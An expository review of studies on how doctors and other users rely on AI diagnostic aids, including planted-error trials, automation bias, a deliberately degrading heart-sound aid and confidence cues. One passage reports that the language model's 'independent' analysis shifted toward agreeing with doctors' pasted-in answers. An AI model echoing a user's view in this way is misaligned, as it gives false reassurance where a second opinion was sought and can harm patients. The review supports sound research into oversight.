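The lesson also made some predictions worse. Accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions.

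Software could do this matching for them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a second model to recognise where the aid was likely to err, then displayed the aid's accuracy on similar cases next to each answer. In an experiment with 272 people predicting incomes, this helped participants judge when to follow the aid, slightly more than showing the aid's own confidence did. But the second model could tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. On-screen recommendations also seemed to do harm in the exam-question experiment, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

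### Successes first or failures first

Instructors also have to decide which examples to show first. Behzad and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and research in which the order of an AI's errors affected how much people over-relied on it. People may therefore give up on a good aid if they see its failures first. If they start with its successes, they may trust it too much, even after they later see it fail.

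Some researchers start with examples the AI gets right. In *AI Knows Best?*, the first five suggestions were always correct, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. Both tutors and online participants later made many errors when its suggestions were wrong. The experiment had no group that saw an early error, so it can't show whether the early correct suggestions contributed.

A lesson can also start with successes by accident. The model happened to be right on all ten examples in the hotel-review tutorials. If an aid is right 95% of the time, ten random examples will include no errors about 60% of the time, so an instructor who wants trainees to see failures has to pick them deliberately.

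In the Berlin simulator experiments, an early failure reduced later errors, but it could do more harm where operators can't check the aid's advice conclusively and may reject good advice. A sensible compromise is to state the aid's true accuracy first and then show successes and failures in pairs, such as a clear scan it read correctly and a grainy one it misread. The contrast draws attention to the feature that affects the aid's accuracy, and the pairing keeps either kind of example from dominating the first impression. None of these experiments tested that order against the alternatives.

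### When the developer updates the model

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag point out that users must update their understanding of the AI whenever it changes. Otherwise, a better aid may bring little benefit. In the earlier example, the operator checks only the old machine's scans and makes 34 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose an update halves the aid's errors from 50 to 25, with only five of them now on the old machine's scans. If the operator keeps checking those scans in the same way, they will make about 32 errors, more than the 25 they would make by accepting all the aid's answers.

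Such changes are routine with language models. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) describes a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, who received one to several hours of onboarding and a brochure of possible uses. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo during the study and later moved to GPT-4o mini. Anything the teachers had learned about the first model's mistakes may not have applied to the second.

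Lessons about what information an aid receives should last longer than lessons about where it errs. If an aid doesn't receive the patient's history, a new model won't either unless the developer changes the inputs. After each update, an organisation could run the old teaching cases through the new model and withdraw any lesson that no longer holds. It would also need new test cases to find any new weak regions.

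### Models that people can use for anything

Everything described so far depends on having a collection of cases with known answers. A developer can assemble one for an aid that reads one kind of scan. A general-purpose language model has no such collection because people can ask it almost anything, so there is no total number of errors from which to calculate coverage. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to say what counts as an error.

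Describing a model's weak regions is more realistic for a single use. A clinic could review the model's advice on its own patients and sort the errors by age group or complaint. But this takes a lot of reviewing. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of Penda's visits found harmful advice at 115. If they had sorted the visits into ten equal groups, each would have contained about 11 or 12 harmful cases on average, enough to reveal a very bad group but not to rank the others reliably.

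Where nobody can list the aid's weak regions, trainees may gain more from practising how to check individual answers. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people decided whether to use a language model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. In their own opinion, these were the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Sources can also mislead people, and seem to have misled some of the dermatology physicians. Practice therefore has to include wrong answers with convincing sources, so that trainees learn to check whether a source supports the answer.

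## Randomised trials of AI courses for doctors

An organisation can teach its staff how AI decision aids work and how to judge their answers, even when nobody can list the kinds of cases an aid handles badly. Doctors in Pakistan have taken 20-hour AI literacy courses of this kind. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors who had completed such a course.

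In the access trial, published in Nature Health, half of the doctors could use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and the other half could not. In the planted-error trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026, all the doctors could see GPT-4o's recommendations, but half of them received some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. All the doctors in both trials had taken a course, so neither trial can show what difference the course made.

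### The course and the scoring

The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. LUMS adds that the doctors in the access trial learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

Both trials scored the doctors in much the same way as an earlier American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. For each written case, the doctor names three possible diagnoses, lists the findings for and against each, picks the most likely one, and suggests up to three next steps, such as tests. Akhtar (2025), in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the registration of the access trial, sets out the points:

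- one point for each plausible diagnosis
- up to two points for the supporting findings, and up to two for the opposing ones
- two points for the best final diagnosis, or one for a reasonable alternative
- two points for a completely correct next step, or one for a partly correct one

The score is the percentage of the available points. A doctor who picks the wrong final diagnosis can still earn most of them, so a loss of 14 points does not mean that 14% more patients would receive a wrong diagnosis. Doctors also earn points for writing out their reasoning in full, which language models do easily but busy doctors often skip.

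### What access to GPT-4o added

Fifty-eight doctors completed the access trial, and each had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% CI 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so the GPT-4o group's higher scores didn't come from spending more time.

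GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it. Like the people judging used-car prices, these doctors would have done better on average by accepting all the aid's answers. But they beat the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of those wins must be due to chance, because two equally good answers rarely get the same mark. If the rest of the pattern is real, instructors could teach doctors to look for red flags and context themselves, even when the model's list of diagnoses is good.

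### Does the course explain the gain?

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023 with 50 American doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4, and none received a course. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% CI −4 to 8). Training may explain why the Pakistani doctors gained 27.5 points while the American doctors showed no clear benefit, but comparing the two trials doesn't establish that.

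*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger when doctors receive AI literacy training along with the model. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, went further and credited the whole 27.5 points to the course. The access trial cannot support that, because the doctors who scored 42.6% had also taken the course. The explanation also looks weaker when the two trials are compared group by group.

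| Average score | United States, no course | Pakistan, after a course |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 74% | 42.6% |
| Doctors who also had a language model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Language model alone | 92% | about 83% |

The American figures are medians and the Pakistani ones are means, so small differences between them mean little. Doctors with a language model scored about the same in both countries, but doctors without one scored more than 30 points lower in Pakistan. The American doctors would therefore have had much less room to improve with or without a course.

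The course may still have helped, since doctors who score 43% on their own might have gained far less from GPT-4o without being taught to use it. Goh and colleagues noted that a model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and suggested that training in prompting might help. With a prompt they had refined over several attempts, the model scored 92% on its own, though it had barely helped the doctors. If such training works, a course should bring doctors' scores closer to that of the model alone. The gap was 16 points in the American trial and 11.5 in the Pakistani one, which is consistent with either a small benefit from the course or none.

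Several other differences between the trials could have contributed:

- The Pakistani doctors had 75 minutes instead of 60.
- They used a later model.
- They took part more than a year later, when doctors everywhere had had more time to get used to chatbots. In the American trial, 29 of the 50 doctors had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month.
- The cases may have differed in difficulty, and different people marked them.
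- The Pakistani doctors without GPT-4o had spent 20 hours learning to use a tool that they then weren't allowed to use, and some may have made less effort as a result.

Goh and colleagues compared doctors by how often they used the chatbot. Those who used it more than once a month gained 5 points from it, while the others lost half a point, but both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero or in the opposite direction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the overall result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

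American doctors have since benefited from language models. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 practising doctors worked through problems about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes this trial and another from 2026, in which doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they or the AI gave the first opinion. Both trials tested access to an AI, not a course, so doctors probably do not need a long course to benefit, though one might increase the benefit.

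### A short course and an open-book test

A much larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* by Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, has the same problem in a simpler form. In it, 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries took a multiple-choice test, watched a 1.5-hour online course on using AI in medicine, then took a second test with different questions. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the pass mark of 80% rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

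The doctors could use GPT-4 only in the second test. Qunaibi and colleagues chose it because GPT models do well on medical exam questions, so a doctor who skipped the course and copied GPT-4's answers would probably have improved as well. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the AI, but they think the AI alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, partly because Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit from access without training.

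That argument depends on the two groups of doctors being alike, and the American doctors started from a much higher score, though on a different kind of test. Within the study by Qunaibi and colleagues, general practitioners started with lower scores than internists and also gained more, improving by 23.7 points compared with 13.7. This fits the simpler explanation that an AI helps most when doctors have the most mistakes to correct.

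The study is more informative about the doctors' beliefs. After the course and the test, nearly three times as many doctors as before thought that AI was right more than 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning. They were also more willing to use it with patients. The course included instructions to evaluate the AI's answers and reasoning carefully, and some doctors may have done so, since they took slightly longer over the second test. But the researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows whether the doctors had become better at noticing wrong answers. Their greater confidence may be justified for exam questions but excessive for their own patients.

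The doctors were also the 19.6% of 1,665 eligible volunteers who completed the course and both tests. A hospital that makes a course compulsory will also have to teach people like those who did not finish.

### Planting errors in the advice

The planted-error trial comes closer to testing whether trained doctors can catch bad advice. Forty-four doctors, 22 in each group, had 75 minutes to work through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for one group and inserted errors in three of the six for the other. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) specifies that the cases came in random order, so doctors couldn't guess which ones to suspect.

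The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically significant but detectable by a trained doctor, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. As evidence, it cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that was not in the case.

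A doctor could catch this error by noticing that the antibodies and drooping eyelids pointed to a different disease, or by looking for the electromyogram and finding that it didn't exist. The second check requires little medical knowledge, and a general course can teach it because language models invent evidence in every field.

The doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The score for the final diagnosis alone was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

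### The loss on the altered cases

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group with planted errors still received correct advice on half of its cases. If doctors in that group matched the other group's 84.9% on their three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 61.7% on the altered ones to average 73.3% overall. Wrong advice would then have lowered their score on the altered cases by about 23 points, or 28 using the adjusted difference, and their score for the final diagnosis by about 29 points.

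Even that figure is an average that includes doctors who never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted GPT-4o. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it would have lost between 33 and 40 points on the altered cases.

The spread of the scores also suggests that the errors badly misled some doctors on some cases, rather than lowering everyone's score a little. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group with planted errors and 19.7 in the other. On the same assumption about the unaltered cases, the standard deviation on the altered ones was about 35 points, so some answers were very poor while others were nearly as good as with correct advice.

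The assumption could be wrong, however. In Berlin, one wrong diagnosis sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. A doctor who noticed that GPT-4o had invented an electromyogram might also have rejected its correct advice on the next case. Some of the lost points would then come from under-reliance on the unaltered cases, and the loss on the altered ones would be smaller than 23 points. Separate averages for the altered and unaltered cases would show whether this happened. The difference matters for training because a course that makes doctors more suspicious would reduce losses from over-reliance but increase losses from under-reliance.

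### Automation bias or just wrong information?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu interpret it as the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor may also misdiagnose a patient after reading an error in a textbook or a colleague's note, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The case of the woman with drooping eyelids fits both explanations. One doctor might have shown automation bias by accepting ALS without looking at the antibody result, letting the recommendation replace their own weighing of the evidence, while another might have weighed everything and reasoned properly from the false belief that the electromyogram was real. Both would have written down the same diagnosis and received much the same score. In AutoCAMS, the researchers could see which readings people had opened before accepting a diagnosis, but a written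 case puts all the findings on the same page, so there is no similar record of what a doctor checked.

It would help to separate the two readings if another group of trained doctors received the same wrong recommendation but were told it came from a human colleague. If they lost just as many points, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that the errors did the damage and that their coming from a machine made little difference. If they lost fewer, the difference would be specific to AI advice. Some doctors also defer to senior colleagues, so the comparison should include a plain reference text with no named author.

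The trial compared doctors who had partly wrong advice with doctors who had correct advice. It had no group without advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have on their own. Qazi nevertheless described the 14 points as a loss "relative to unassisted physicians" in a 2026 talk. The 23-point difference on the altered cases combines the help that correct advice would have given with any harm that the wrong advice did.

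The harm from a wrong recommendation could be quite small. Trained doctors without GPT-4o scored 42.6% in the access trial, well below the 61.7% estimated for trained doctors given a wrong recommendation in the planted-error trial. The comparison is loose because the cases in the planted-error trial may have been easier. But a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still raise the score if it includes useful findings and sensible tests, though those extra points would not help a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

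| Question | Comparison that would answer it | Trial that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI help trained doctors? | With and without the AI | Access trial |
| Do trained doctors do worse when some advice is wrong? | Correct and partly wrong advice | Planted-error trial |
| Is wrong advice worse than none? | Wrong advice and no advice, on the same cases | Neither |
| Is the problem specific to AI? | The same error from an AI and from another source | Neither |
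| Does the course help? | Trained and untrained doctors, with both correct and wrong advice | Neither |

### The missing untrained group

No published trial appears to have given the same wrong advice to doctors who had taken an AI course and doctors who hadn't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of accuracy cues by Qazi's group, again included only trained doctors. The closest evidence comes from studies that have some of the groups needed for this comparison.

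Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 American clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. When an AI gave them systematically biased predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided accuracy. The planted-error trial has no unaided baseline, but this study does, and it shows that wrong advice can leave clinicians less accurate than they would be without AI. The 11.3-point fall can't be used to estimate how much wrong advice lowers the performance of untrained doctors in Pakistan, however. It is measured from unaided accuracy, while the 14-point fall is measured from performance with correct advice, and the tasks and scoring also differ.

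The trained doctors in Pakistan could also be compared with the dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues, whose experiment included no AI course. Those physicians had seen the aid's sources, and they abandoned a correct answer for the aid's wrong one in about a third of the cases where this was possible. The doctors in Pakistan scored an estimated 62% for the final diagnosis on the altered cases. Neither figure suggests that a course makes doctors immune to bad advice. Comparing them can't show whether a course helps, because the dermatology figure counts only physicians who had first answered correctly, while the Pakistan figure includes doctors who would have been wrong anyway.

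EndoAI (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one while they answered 25 exam-style questions. The misleading explanations often began with accurate statements and used them to support a wrong conclusion. The students hadn't yet begun their main clinical rotations, and the no-advice group answered only 21% of the questions correctly. Wrong advice can't lower such a low score by much, so these students would be a poor group for testing a course on resisting it.

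Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. The students who had done worst by themselves benefited most. Everyone heard the lecture, so again it is impossible to tell whether it reduced the number of students whose rankings got worse.

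Students whose rankings improved and students whose rankings got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The ratings measured how much students thought the AI had influenced them, and both groups correctly reported that it had changed their minds. The ratings don't show whether students could tell helpful influence from harmful, though Hayden and colleagues take them as a sign that students could not do so reliably. To find out, an instructor would have to ask students how likely they thought their new ranking was to be right.

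Still, the exercise gives a teacher each person's answer from before they saw the advice, which neither of Qazi's trials does. In a discussion afterwards, the teacher can ask the 26 students which statement persuaded them and what in the case contradicted it. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such practice with teaching about AI's limitations and a faculty-led discussion.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomised American adults either to act out the training of a language model or to do a comparison activity. The role-play group scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for the comparison group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limitations. Without a comparison group, the researchers could easily have credited the role play with the whole fall in trust. The study concerned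 lay people and persuasion by AI, so its results don't show how doctors would respond to a wrong diagnosis.

Qunaibi and colleagues decided against adding a group without the course because they expected few doctors to sit through long tests without the course as a reward. A waiting list would solve that problem, since half of the doctors would take the course before the test and the other half after it. Within each half, some doctors would get correct advice throughout, and others would get planted errors in some cases. The correct advice is needed because a course that taught doctors to reject all advice would otherwise look like a success.

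Such a trial would need more doctors than either of Qazi's. The confidence interval around the 14-point loss implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. With four groups of 22, the difference between the trained and untrained doctors' losses would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, so the trial would reliably detect only a course that removed about 11.5 or more of the 14 points. To detect a course that halved the loss, it would need about 60 doctors in each group, or 240 in total, about three quarters of the number who completed the study by Qunaibi and colleagues.

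## Whether experts notice a failing aid, and whether prompts help

In the planted-error trial, wrong recommendations were randomly mixed with correct ones, so the doctors never had a long run of good advice to get used to. In everyday use, an aid may work well for months and then start failing, perhaps because of a software update, a faulty sensor or a change in the patients. Hospitals that leave the final decision to a doctor are partly relying on that doctor to notice the failure.

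### An aid that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, staged such a failure. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visual displays of each, and classified each sound as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

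The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the drop, because half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing each recommendation, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

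The advice was worthless by the third block, in which the system called three of the five abnormal sounds and three of the five normal ones abnormal. In the fourth block, it was wrong about every sound, so anyone who had recognised this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite.

The blocks always came in the same order, and the failure was faster and more complete than most real ones would be. Schlicker and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched displays. The displays alone probably did little harm, because participants who answered before seeing the advice saw the same mismatch and their first answers didn't get much worse. Doctors on a ward could also use the patient's other signs, but they would have less time and more distractions.

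Whether these participants failed as overseers depends on the purpose of the oversight. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block, when accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. They missed the second in the other three blocks. A hospital that wants its doctors to guard against a broken aid needs the second standard. To meet the first, doctors mostly have to accept good advice, which takes different practice from keeping to their own judgement when the advice is poor, so an instructor should know which standard the hospital wants.

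### Losing confidence in the wrong judge

Participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Among those who answered first, confidence in that answer had dropped by the third block, although the answers were about as accurate as before. Trust in the system did not clearly drop until the fourth block, and even then it had fallen only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

This mistake was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and believes the system is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the doctor should expect the system to be right and the doctor wrong in 19.2% of cases, and the reverse in 3.2%. When they disagree, the doctor should therefore think the system is six times as likely to be right, and should usually defer to it.

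The number of disagreements should change the doctor's mind. On these figures, the doctor should expect about two in ten cases. In the last block this doctor would meet about eight, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 such blocks. But a doctor who settles each disagreement separately, without counting them, will attribute every one to their own mistake. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the stated 96% encouraged this.

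Confidence also mattered in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an aid. In their final estimates, they gave the aid's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. More experienced pathologists, and those who had been more confident working alone, relied on the aid less. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

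### Ten good answers first

An aid can also gain users' trust by being right at the start. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
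|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so nobody can tell how much the ten good suggestions contributed. It also had no unaided readings, so the table compares good advice with bad but doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. An aid that was wrong on 30% of cases would also be unlikely to last long in a clinic.

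Experience seems to protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the AI.

An aid's misses can be harder to notice than its false alarms, which give the reader something to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers judged mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial aid. For cancers that the aid missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. They did better on cases with false alarms, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the images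 with missed cancers slightly less often and for less time. The set contained far more aid errors than a normal clinic would see, but the results suggest that trainees need practice with missing alerts even if they are good at dismissing false ones.

This problem may not be specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, a comparison that neither trial in Pakistan made. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If that holds generally, a lesson on why AI fails will leave out part of the problem, which is how doctors weigh anyone's advice when they are unsure.

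### When patients' outcomes contradict the aid

Doctors can sometimes judge advice by whether the patient recovers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from such outcomes, using two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

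The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

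The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may have judged the drug only by how often treated patients got better. In the second experiment, they could have compared these patients with the roughly 25 they left untreated on average, who recovered just as often. But this doesn't explain why they rated the drug lower for the other group, because treated patients recovered equally often under both labels.

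The physicians had some excuse for following the labels. They knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. A doctor who overturned an established classification after 60 patients would usually be making a mistake. In the first experiment, a typical physician could compare about 27 treated patients in one group with 17 in the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been sensible, but think the ratings should still have followed the evidence more closely.

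In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they used the drug. A course that only made physicians more sceptical of AI in general might therefore have changed little. They would have gained more from learning to compare treated with untreated patients, and from noticing that the AI's labels influenced which patients they treated and therefore what evidence they collected.

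### Making the doctor answer first

The simplest kind of cognitive forcing has operators record a judgement before they see the advice. Half the participants in the heart-sound experiment did this, and Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to catch more of the system's errors.

Participants who answered before seeing the recommendation did no better in the last block. They scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block alone runs from about −2 to 27 points. This is fairly good evidence that answering first didn't help with this failure, but only weak evidence that it does harm. Participants who answered first often gave up a correct answer, perhaps because they had come to doubt their own answers more than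 the system's.

The order also made little overall difference when the AI was usually right. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 American doctors the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. The doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and criticised each diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6).

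Counting only the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so its influence usually helped. For doctors who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

When doctors answered first and pasted their answers into the system along with the case, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, moved towards theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them beforehand, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. Telling the AI to disregard the doctor's answers didn't fully prevent this. A doctor whose first impression is wrong may therefore get agreement when they expected a second opinion. Trainees should learn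 to submit the case alone and add their own answer only after the AI has given its analysis.

Recording a first answer may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes more time. It also gives a hospital a record of how accurate its doctors are without the aid. Their experiment didn't include training in what to do when the first answer and the advice differ, and they list this among the topics for future research.

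### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another approach is to warn the doctor when a particular piece of advice looks doubtful. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed showing users how confident the system is in each output. Qazi and his colleagues have since tested such a warning on doctors who had already taken an AI course.

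In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), which suggests that the doctors' training had left them room to improve.

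The trial's registration, also titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, sets out how to calculate the rating. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

- red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests
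- orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if all three models are 100% confident

Safety warnings stay on the screen even when the light is green.

Averaging the models' ratings can hide a low rating that would be a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75% and produce a red light. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 55% average about 82% and produce an orange light, even though the 55% rating indicates serious doubt.

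The rating is also likely to fail when doctors most need it. GPT-5.1 helps rate its own advice, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. If all three models would have made an error, they will probably give a high rating to advice that contains it. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors in this trial, and the models may detect such errors more easily than their own.

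Errors were also much more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. Suppose the light is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 84% of red lights will be on wrong recommendations. If only 10% are wrong, that falls to 37%. In 1,000 cases, there would then be 135 right recommendations with a red light and 20 wrong ones with no red light. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light might check those 20 less carefully than they would have without it.

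The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice. If all of it came from the three cases with wrong advice, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. A red light on right advice could also lower scores on those cases, and the average would not show that loss. To judge the light, a hospital would need separate results for right and wrong advice, each with and without a red light.

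Both cues appeared together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light is the better candidate because, unlike a general accuracy figure, it distinguishes one recommendation from another. In the heart-sound experiment, the accuracy figure may have made people too trusting, though the way a trainer presents it might matter. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared students who were told that an AI was 20% wrong, that it was 80% correct, or neither, and found that warnings about error reduced the bias people acquired from the AI.

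A light like this is a second decision aid, so doctors who use it need training in its errors too. They should practise on cases where the advice is wrong but the light is orange or green, and on cases where the advice is right but the light is red. Otherwise they may learn to follow the light the way others follow the advice.

### What one doctor can learn to see

Some failures leave evidence in the case itself. The recommendation may cite a test that nobody performed, or the display may not match the heart sound. An instructor can stage these errors, show trainees the contradiction, and have them look for it next time.

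A rising error rate is harder to notice because each wrong answer may look plausible. The table shows how often the doctor from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time alone, should expect to disagree with an aid whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's own.

| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements in one doctor's 10 cases | Disagreements in 200 cases from 20 such doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 | 45 |
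| 90% | 2.6 | 52 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 88 |
| 0% | 8 | 160 |

Suppose a hospital teaches doctors to count how often they disagree with the aid and to report six or more disagreements in any block of ten answers. If the aid is really 96% accurate, about 1% of blocks will lead to a false report. If every answer is wrong, 97% of blocks will lead to a report, but if accuracy has fallen to 60%, only about 24% will. Training can therefore help one doctor recognise a collapse in accuracy, but the doctor will often mistake a partial decline for a run of difficult cases, even when it would harm many patients.

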